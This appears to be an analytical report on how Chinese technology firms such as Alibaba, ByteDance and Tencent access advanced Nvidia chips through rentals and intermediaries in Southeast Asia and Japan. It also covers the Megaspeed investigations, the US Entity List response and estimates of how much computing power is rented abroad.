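In March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center to process it, according to Asia Times, citing a Wall Street Journal report from that June. If each server held the usual eight chips, they rented about 2,400 chips. The Journal said the trip did not appear to break any law. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story, according to an AFP report in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports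 that the country is being used* (2025).

The engineers brought in Chinese data, which the US chip rules do not cover, and rented machines already in Malaysia. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, described the general method to Asia Times as sending data abroad, training the model there and bringing it back.

By late 2025 the practice was common among the largest companies. In November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, in data centers run by non-Chinese companies. According to Techzine's summary of the report, such training had increased steadily since April, when the US government restricted the H20. Chinese companies were also short of computing at home because several were developing larger models at once. DeepSeek was an exception because it had built up a stock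 of Nvidia chips before the bans and could still train in China.

Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on which chips the companies used. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) says the servers used H20s, while Techzine says only that the companies wanted more powerful Nvidia chips than they could get in China. A Malaysian owner could lawfully buy H20s after April 2025, but it could also buy H100s and Blackwells, which are much better for training. The Financial Times's sources had direct knowledge, so its report is good evidence that training moved abroad, but it is not good evidence of which chips were used.

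Demand for renting computing abroad continued after the US government allowed some H200 sales to China. Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, Asia Times reports, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips remained unavailable in China.

### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, uses about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Aivres sold 32 server racks to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer, which retells the Wall Street Journal's investigation. Each rack is an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that links 72 Blackwell GPUs so that they can work almost as one machine:

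32 × 72 = 2,304 chips

Tom's Hardware explains that a company in Jakarta operates the chips and INF Tech has remote access to them. PC Gamer's statement that the chips "made their way to China" is therefore misleading. Lawyers told reporters the arrangement was legal.

The seller, Aivres, attracted as much attention as the user. Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. That stake is below the 50 percent threshold at which BIS's affiliates rule would have extended Inspur's listing to Aivres, and BIS suspended the rule in November 2025.

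This is one of the better documented deals. The seller, owner and user are named, and the number of racks matches the number of chips. It is also small. Tan considers 2,300 Blackwells enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That may understate what INF Tech could do, since DeepSeek said it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which are slower chips.

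### Tencent in Japan and Australia

Datasection is a Tokyo company that sold data analytics and marketing services until it turned to AI computing. It owns Nvidia B200s in a data center near Osaka and rents out the computing, according to Benzinga (2025). The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one large customer, which people familiar with the matter identified as Tencent. Barron's separately named Tencent, also citing an unnamed source. Datasection's chief executive told Barron's, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable.

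In a passage that Wccftech quotes, the Financial Times reported that the customer has access, through a third party, to "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. Some later accounts say, less carefully, that Tencent rented all of them. Datasection had ordered the 15,000 chips for both Osaka and Sydney, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

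Datasection's accounts support much of this without naming Tencent. *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (w.media, 2026) reports that a Tokyo intermediary called NauNau Japan accounted for 30.5 billion yen (about $197 million) of revenue in the year to March 2026, nearly all of Datasection's AI business. The customer behind NauNau is "one of the world's largest cloud service providers". Datasection expects 79.9 billion yen (about $516 million) from this relationship in the following year. Those amounts are plausible for contracts of $1.2 billion spread over a few years. It is therefore well established that Datasection has one very large customer, but the customer's identification as Tencent rests on two news reports that Datasection has declined to confirm or deny.

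Datasection was probably running well under 20,180 GPUs in May 2026, although w.media reported that it was operating that many in Japan, Australia and Thailand on May 18. According to the same article, about 10,000 newer B300s in Sydney would start running in phases from July, and a 5,000-chip cluster in Bangkok was a probable future project.

Tencent could not have bought these chips itself without a license, even for use in Japan, a close US ally. The OECD's AI incident database lists the deal as a way around the controls, though one that did not violate the rules then in force (OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025)).

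### ByteDance and Aolani

Aolani was founded in late 2023 and had rented H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. On March 12, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported a far larger plan for 500 NVL72 racks, which would contain 36,000 B200 chips and cost more than $2.5 billion. Reuters reported that ByteDance wanted the chips for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers abroad. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

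Aolani confirmed that it had about $100 million of hardware at the time. At a rough $40,000 per chip, that is about 2,500 chips, so the plan would have increased its stock many times over. The price also looks high next to Indosat's:

$2.5 billion ÷ 36,000 ≈ $69,400 per chip

$100 million ÷ 2,304 ≈ $43,400 per chip

The larger sum may include networking and other equipment, or one of the reported figures may be inaccurate.

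ByteDance also planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell them to China, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). Aolani's purchase would have been in addition to that spending, since Aolani would own the chips.

The plan depended on Aolani's ability to borrow. In the fall of 2026, the company began inviting banks to join a $480 million loan for GPUs in Malaysia, enough for about 6,900 chips at the higher price above. The US government announced its remote access rule on November 16. The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026) reports that within two days, bankers at five lenders had discussed pulling out or staying out of the deal and had frozen work on it. Aolani said it was working with regulators so that the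 project could comply with the rule and go ahead.

The plan for 36,000 chips is well sourced and partly confirmed by the owner, but these reports don't show that Aolani installed all of them. ByteDance has no trouble borrowing money. Citigroup and JPMorgan were coordinating a $29.6 billion loan for it that September, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. But ByteDance still needed a license to buy B200s for Malaysia in its own name.

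### ByteDance's own data centers

ByteDance also invests in facilities abroad for its own services. Its project in Thailand is worth 842 billion baht (around $25 billion), about ten times the value of the planned Aolani hardware. It is planning data centers in Brazil and in Finland, where TikTok intends to store European users' data. It allocated $350 million to build data centers in the Johor area, according to *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*.

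These sums are a poor guide to how much AI computing ByteDance will have, because TikTok also needs buildings, electricity, disks and general-purpose processors to store and deliver enormous quantities of video. Keeping European data in Finland does not require advanced chips. TikTok's recommendation system is a form of AI and can run on accelerators, but it needs them for inference and regular retraining, and weaker chips can do much of that work.

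The headquarters test applied to ByteDance's purchases in all four countries, so to get the best chips ByteDance needed either a license or a local company that would rent them out. Ontiveros and colleagues observed that whenever ByteDance moves into a new area, it also contracts with local companies that rent out GPUs, and they expected the same as it expanded in Europe and Latin America. A TikTok site in Brazil or Finland could therefore have rented AI clusters nearby, but the site's size does not show whether it does.

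### Builders with Chinese roots

Many of these machines are in buildings that belong to neither the chip owner nor the user. The most important builder is DayOne, which GDS set up in Singapore in 2022 as its international arm and renamed in January 2025. GDS still owns 25 percent of the company. DayOne has sites in Singapore, Johor, Batam, Bangkok, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Finland, according to Asia Times.

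Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that ByteDance is by far DayOne's largest customer by committed power, followed by Oracle. They credit DayOne with building a site from scratch and bringing it to full operation in less than twelve months, using modular construction methods that Chinese operators had developed in China. Saving a year or two on construction matters a great deal to companies racing to install GPUs.

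DayOne's Chinese origins did not matter under the export rules as long as it supplied only space, power and cooling. Where Oracle is the tenant, Oracle imports the chips. It is harder to tell how the rules apply to the larger share of DayOne's capacity, which ByteDance leases directly. Asia Times cites industry experts who say that Chinese companies can install their own server cabinets in Southeast Asian data centers as well as rent computing there. Installing their own H100s or Blackwells would have required a license. No public inventory shows what is in ByteDance's halls, which may hold ordinary servers, older or weaker accelerators, or machines that it rents from another company.

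Bridge Data Centres, another Singapore company, was the overseas business of the Chinese data center group Chindata. It now belongs to the US investment firm Bain Capital, and ByteDance is among the clients of its Malaysian facilities, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Bridge also sold capacity to Megaspeed, a chip buyer under US investigation that has links to Alibaba, but replaced it with another cloud company in early 2026. Zdata, a smaller Chinese builder whose clients include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, sought about $500 million for a project in Johor, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Data Center Firm Zdata Seeks $500 Million Private Loan* (2025).

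Such builders announce far more capacity than is in use. Ontiveros and colleagues expected DayOne to have commitments for more than a gigawatt by mid-2026, with only half of it operating. In *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian project said that operators may reserve electricity years early to lock in the price, with half of it intended for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialize because of the new US rule.

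A data center operator that imports no chips itself can still lose money if its tenants cannot get them, and lenders responded to that risk. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause on US chip rules to a loan of up to $6.6 billion for Bridge, according to Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*. The clause makes Bridge responsible for following the rules and could let the banks declare a default after a breach. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) reports that DayOne paused its plans for a US stock market listing. By early December, lenders in the region were increasingly asking borrowers to prove that they held US export licenses before drawing money to buy chips (The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026)).

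## Alibaba, Megaspeed and the Johor data centers

Alibaba runs its own cloud region in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, also agreed to rent Nvidia computing in Johor from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are now investigating. The Megaspeed arrangement is the best documented case of a Chinese cloud provider obtaining advanced chips abroad, because company filings, press interviews and internal contract records each describe part of it.

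### Alibaba Cloud's Malaysian regions

Kuala Lumpur was Alibaba Cloud's only Malaysian region from October 2017 until June 2026, when the company opened a second region in Johor with two data centers. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026) describes the opening as an addition to Alibaba's largest base in Southeast Asia and a way to profit from demand spilling over from Singapore.

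In September Alibaba Cloud said it would expand in Malaysia again within twelve months. At the time, it had 107 availability zones in 31 regions worldwide. ServerNews reported that by November 22 the company had opened a third data center in Johor, its sixth in Malaysia.

These are Alibaba's own sites, so the headquarters test covered any advanced chips it bought for them. BIS confirmed this in its May 2026 guidance, according to Quartz (2026). Alibaba offers its Lingjun clusters in Johor but does not say which accelerators they contain. Megaspeed put its chips in other companies' buildings.

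### Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex

Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed's most important subsidiary for this case is Speedmatrix, in Malaysia.

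Apex also dates from 2023. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) traces its ownership through a Cayman Islands company, Cloud Intelligence, to Alibaba Group. Apex's registered address is in a Singapore building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease.

Corporate records connect the two groups. On June 18, 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex, giving Apex a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on November 11, 2026, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026).

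The US investment firm Culper Research had highlighted this link in May 2026, alleging that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, so it stood to gain if investors believed the allegation. The pledge confirms that a financial relationship exists but does not show how large it is.

*Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report of November 18, 2026, on how the business worked. Two people told the newspaper that Alibaba would commit to being a customer of a regional company such as Megaspeed. Megaspeed used the commitment to raise money, bought Nvidia chips and installed them in data centers that others ran. Alibaba and its own customers could then use the chips remotely.

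### The internal contract records

On December 1, 2026, Reuters reported on records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carries the Reuters text, says that the sum includes deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping transactions. It could count the same server twice, once when Apex paid a deposit for it and again when Speedmatrix ordered it. The total is therefore much larger than the value of the hardware.

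The largest entries with Apex are these:

| What Apex was to receive | Amount | Date or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 615 computing modules | $2.12 billion refundable deposit | March 2025 |
| 440 systems with Blackwell chips | $1.52 billion refundable deposit | March 2025 |
| 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity | $1.1 billion | Delivery by February 28, 2026 |
| 2,248 computing modules | $445 million | Not given |
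| 625 systems in Indonesia | About $340 million | Not given |

The two deposits amend the same agreement, which runs to March 2028, so one may partly replace the other. Both come to about $3.45 million per unit. The units are probably racks, because Indosat paid a similar price, about $3.1 million, for each of the 72-chip racks that INF Tech uses in Jakarta. At 72 chips each, 440 racks would hold 31,680 Blackwell chips, and 615 would hold 44,280.

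Speedmatrix bought much of its hardware from Aivres, the California server maker that also supplied Indosat. Its largest orders were:

- 249 modules with Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips, for $804 million, plus $136 million of components
- 2,362 servers with H100s, for $578 million
- 2,248 servers with H200s, for $547 million
- 1,088 more servers with H100s, for $265 million
- 818 more servers with H200s, for about $199 million

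The H100 and H200 servers cost roughly $244,000 each, a plausible price for a server with eight chips. If the orders are separate and Aivres filled all of them, they total about 52,100 H100 and H200 chips and 17,900 Blackwell chips.

Two of these orders match Apex's agreements closely. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and Apex contracted for 2,248 modules. The other match is in computing power. Nvidia rates a 72-chip GB300 rack at 180 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity:

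249 × 180 = 44,820 petaflops

This is exactly the extra capacity in Apex's $1.1 billion agreement. Speedmatrix therefore very probably ordered both batches to serve Alibaba, although Reuters does not draw this conclusion.

According to the records, Speedmatrix or its sister companies also agreed to lease 96 megawatts of data center capacity from YTL DC South for seven years at a cost of $897 million, and considered a 100-megawatt site from Computility Technology. They had smaller leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science.

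A contract approval is good evidence of what a company intended to buy, but not of what it received, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through. The GB300 order is particularly doubtful because it dates from July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Aivres, a separate company, could have supplied the racks from its own purchases, but Nvidia could also have refused to provide the chips.

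### Who owned the chips

On paper, Megaspeed's subsidiaries owned the chips and Apex was their customer. Speedmatrix placed the orders, and its pledge to Apex makes sense only if Speedmatrix owned the equipment.

Apex's deposits were about as large as the price of the racks. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion up front for computing power in Southeast Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). A customer that pays the whole cost of the hardware, can get its money back and holds a claim on the machines is much like a lender.

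This matters because Apex needed a US license to buy the chips itself, but could lawfully rent them if Speedmatrix was the real buyer. Large advance payments are also a normal way for a small cloud company to finance a big order. But Speedmatrix seems to have bought specific batches of servers for Apex with Apex's money, and a supplier who knew this would have struggled to argue that the chips were not for Alibaba.

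Megaspeed may itself have counted as headquartered in China. Its parent, Swiftdata, is a Singapore company, but *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) describes Alice Huang as one of Megaspeed's key controllers and says she was not based in Singapore. BIS never defined "headquartered", and it treats Hong Kong as part of China. If Megaspeed's managers ran it from Hong Kong or the mainland, its suppliers may have needed a license for every advanced chip, whoever the customer was.

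Reuters could not determine whether anyone obtained the licenses that these sales may have required. US authorities have not publicly said which account of the ownership they accept.

### Who used the chips

Five people told the New York Times that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at YTL's data center in Johor. The Reuters records support this. They include a large lease with YTL and monthly computing agreements with Apex from late 2024, worth around $14 million to $16 million each. The monthly agreements suggest that Alibaba was already using some capacity then, before the large Blackwell deposits.

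It is much less clear what the chips were used for. According to AsiaOne, the records do not name the end users or show whether anyone in China connected to the machines. Alibaba could have used them to train its own Qwen models, serve customers in Southeast Asia or rent capacity to other Chinese companies.

The New York Times also reported that Alibaba co-founded Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, where researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. The newspaper said it was unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips went from Alibaba to the lab. Stanciuc writes that Alibaba called the report "groundless" and denied doing military work. Alibaba's role in founding the lab is weak evidence that the lab used the servers in Malaysia.

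Ordinary commercial use of such machines over a network did not require a US license at the time. Alibaba's use of Speedmatrix's machines could therefore have been lawful even if their sale to Speedmatrix was not.

### Whether any chips went to China

Two of the people who spoke to the New York Times said smugglers sometimes took chips to China that were meant for data centers like the one in Johor. This is the most direct allegation, but the sources are unnamed, and Stanciuc's summary gives no chip type, quantity or date.

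Singaporean police have investigated a similar case, in which companies bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Police were trying to find out whether the servers then went on to another destination, contrary to what the companies had declared, but the ministry does not say that they did.

Bloomberg reported on November 28 that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The report is evidence that restricted chips reached China, but the link to Huang alone does not prove that Megaspeed supplied them.

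The contract records do not show any hardware reaching China. They do include a $42 million supplement for 166 units with H800s. This purchase is odd because Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, and a non-Chinese company in Singapore could lawfully buy the H100, which has faster links. Megaspeed may simply have found the H800s cheaper or easier to get after the 2023 rule stopped Nvidia from selling them to China.

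Alibaba denies any diversion. A spokesperson told the Straits Times that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", Liang reports. That statement is about moving chips and does not dispute that Apex rented them. Megaspeed has said it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and says verifiable evidence does not support the reports about its business, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

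There is strong evidence that Alibaba rented computing from Megaspeed, but much weaker evidence that Megaspeed's chips went to China. Both could be true if Alibaba remotely used some chips in Johor and others were sent to China.

### The US and Singaporean investigations

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations. According to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. As of December 1, 2026, there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control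 inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025. It concerns offenses under Singaporean law, mainly possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The ministry says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed on June 24, 2025, the day of the BIS inspection. Police interviewed Alice Huang and took her passport that day.

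To prove a false declaration, the police needed records from abroad showing where the servers ended up. They sought information from Supermicro, a US server supplier, but the company gave limited cooperation. Singapore asked US authorities for help several times from July 2025 and says it received little.

In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense connected with the declarations. It gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving police inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Megaspeed told Newsweek that she had left the company on August 30, 2025 (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

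The case received little public attention until November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. In their joint statement of November 16, the two US departments cited the public attention as a reason for commenting on an open investigation. Singapore had published its own account four days earlier. On November 24 its prime minister said the country was working with the United States to enforce chip export rules (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

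### The Entity List and DayOne's decision

On November 23, 2026, a week after announcing its rule on remote access, BIS added Apex and six companies in the Megaspeed group to the Entity List. The six are Megaspeed International and its parent Swiftdata in Singapore; Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International, which BIS lists under Malaysia; and Megaspeed (Thailand).

Bot Mutiny reports that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not find that any diversion had happened. It can list a company on this basis without the proof a criminal conviction requires, so the listing adds little to the evidence that chips went to China.

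Suppliers now need a license to send the seven companies anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Speedmatrix may therefore be unable to get spare parts or new network equipment. The change is smaller for Apex, which already needed a license for advanced chips. The listing restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, so it does not by itself forbid Apex to keep using Speedmatrix's existing servers.

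Alibaba's cloud regions in Malaysia are not on the list. BIS's affiliates rule, if it is in force, would extend Apex's listing to companies in which Apex owns at least half, but not to Alibaba or its other subsidiaries.

Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said it would "seek all legal avenues" to defend itself. The Pentagon had already put Alibaba on its 1260H list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and Alibaba sued and won an initial victory, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网's *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026).

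The listing quickly affected Megaspeed's landlords. On November 24 DayOne, formerly the international arm of GDS, started telling lenders that it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, says Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne. That is less than a fifth of the capacity in the YTL agreement. The DayOne space may be what the $66 million GDS lease in Megaspeed's records covers.

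The Entity List probably did not require DayOne, as a landlord, to end the lease. But DayOne depends on bank loans and wants to sell shares in the United States, so it has strong reasons to avoid a blacklisted tenant. If the lease ends, Speedmatrix will have to move the servers to another building in Malaysia or sell them. Shipping them to one of its own sites in another country would be a reexport to a listed company and would need a US license.

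## How much computing power Chinese firms use abroad and what it can run

No government or company publishes how many AI chips Chinese firms rent abroad. BIS was still mapping these rentals in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Independent estimates for 2026 center on about a million H100-equivalents, but they depend heavily on a few large sites in Southeast Asia. A copied AI model could run on a tiny fraction of that capacity.

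### Counting chips

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in spring 2026. It covers chips inside China and those Chinese firms use remotely, and converts each type to H100-equivalents by its peak 8-bit speed.

| Supply | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
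| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips rest largely on company filings and shipment data, while the rental figure comes from a simulation. The author gave each known or suspected project a range of possible sizes, had a computer repeatedly pick a value from each range and add them up, and took the median total. INF Tech's cluster has a narrow range because its chip count is known, while the ByteDance-Oracle cluster near Johor adds the most uncertainty of any project. The author also multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals, which is close to guessing. ChinaTalk calls this part of the count "the mother of all uncertainties".

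Deals with a published chip count add up to about 240,000 H100-equivalents, far short of a million, and some of the chips may never have arrived. The total includes INF Tech's cluster, Datasection's whole stock, Aolani's planned purchase and Megaspeed's server orders. It also includes more than 2,000 B200s in Norway that ByteDance gained access to, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Each Blackwell chip is counted as 2.5 H100s, a ratio that ChinaTalk takes from the research institute Epoch AI.

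The Oracle cluster would have to supply most of the difference. In one forecast, it would have perhaps 250,000 B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, by the summer of 2026, or about 625,000 H100-equivalents. If Oracle built more slowly, the total for all Chinese rentals could be well below a million.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese customers rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents, and thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound, which comes from reports of actual Chinese rentals. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that don't offer cloud services and the capacity that leading US AI developers use. Customers anywhere could rent the remaining 9 million or so.

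In a companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino approached the total from the other direction by estimating how much computing Chinese AI needs. He thinks that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. If chips used for inference are busy 55 percent of the time, that takes about 431,000 of them. Training adds another 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment:

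558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The result matches the chip count because the last step uses 20 percent, but it could just as easily have used 10 percent, which gives 5.6 million, or 30 percent, which gives 1.9 million. The 20 percent figure also fits rented chips poorly, because a company paying rent on chips has a strong reason to keep them busy.

### The rented share of China's total

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that rentals abroad make up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 percent by 2027, Garcia Herrero reports. ServerNews gives the quantities behind these shares:

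| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| China's total, in H100-equivalents | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Of which rented abroad | 1 million | 2.8 million |

The 2027 figures are projected from trends before the November 2026 rule, according to *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, 정's (2026) Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal report. If those trends continued, rentals would account for more than 40 percent of the growth between the two years.

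ChinaTalk puts rentals at 36 percent of the total, compared with IFP's 23 percent. Their counts of rented chips are nearly the same, so the gap comes mostly from their counts of chips inside China, which are 1.8 million H100-equivalents for ChinaTalk and 3.6 million for IFP.

ChinaTalk's and IFP's figures differ partly because ChinaTalk's run mostly to the end of 2025 and IFP's to the end of 2026, and China added chips quickly in between. The Chinese government put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). By the end of July 2026, the official figure had passed 2.45 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). If these are 16-bit speeds, they correspond to about 1.6 million and 2.5 million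 H100-equivalents. The first is close to ChinaTalk's count, and the second is between ChinaTalk's and IFP's.

The estimates also differ on smuggling. IFP attributes 22 percent of the 2026 total, or about a million H100-equivalents, to smuggled chips. For the end of 2025, ChinaTalk's median is 452,000 and Epoch AI's is 660,000. All of these estimates are uncertain, and ChinaTalk's median for chips smuggled in 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single case.

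Another forecast was that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000 B300-equivalents. Legally imported H200s would make up about 60 percent of the total and Huawei's Ascends about 25 percent, with the rest smuggled or made illegally abroad. The forecast excluded rentals because a renter doesn't own the chips. It covers only one year's addition to the chips China owns, whereas ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is the stock from all years plus rentals.

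### Estimates in megawatts

Garcia Herrero measures data center capacity instead of chips. She estimates that 32 percent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, based on the owners and tenants she could identify. On the same basis, the share is above 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share across the four countries would be 63 percent.

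IFP's 32 percent for 2027 is a share of China's computing power and is unrelated to her 32 percent, which is a share of the data center capacity in four other countries.

Her estimate also doesn't measure how many accelerators Chinese companies use. It counts any building whose owner is linked to China, so it could include a hall that DayOne leases to Oracle, regardless of who uses Oracle's chips. It also includes space for ordinary servers.

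Even the total data center capacity of Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand is uncertain. The *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026), by the Chinese state research academy CAICT, puts it at about 4 gigawatts in 2025. The figure for Singapore comes from its government, but CAICT extrapolated Malaysia's and Indonesia's from past growth and based Thailand's on investment. CAICT's total for Malaysia is 1,063 megawatts, but companies have contracted for more than 2,300 megawatts in the Malaysian state of Johor alone, according to research cited by the Chinese magazine Caijing. Much of the contracted capacity doesn't exist yet. Published figures for data center capacity in China itself differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

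A rough conversion gives an upper limit. If 250,000 B300s fill the 600 to 700 megawatts forecast for the ByteDance-Oracle cluster, each chip takes about 2.6 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. On CAICT's total, Garcia Herrero's base case is about 1.3 gigawatts:

1,300,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.6 = 500,000 chips, or about 1.25 million H100-equivalents

The actual figure must be lower, because many of these buildings hold ordinary servers or older accelerators that do less work per kilowatt.

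The same problem affects the smuggling estimate in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If all of those chips were Blackwells, they would amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but a mix with many H100s would come to much less.

### What rented capacity can train

DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. An H800 counts as one H100-equivalent. A cluster of 400 B200s equals about 1,000 H100-equivalents, so it could complete the same run in roughly 116 days if it ran as efficiently.

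Training a larger model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed. The 400 B200s would need almost eight years to do this, while the 36,000 that Aolani planned to install could finish in about a month.

Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, so a million H100-equivalents scattered across many sites can't easily train one together. ChinaTalk argues that communication delays probably prevent Chinese firms from using their rented chips for large-scale training at all. This is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in Southeast Asia. Training depends heavily on fast communication between the chips in a cluster, but a delay between the cluster and an engineer in Beijing hardly affects it. A reader of the ChinaTalk article replied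 that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

Data center professionals told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now train abroad and run inference at home. This makes good use of the chips available in each place, since the H20s they have at home suit inference better than training. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing abroad.

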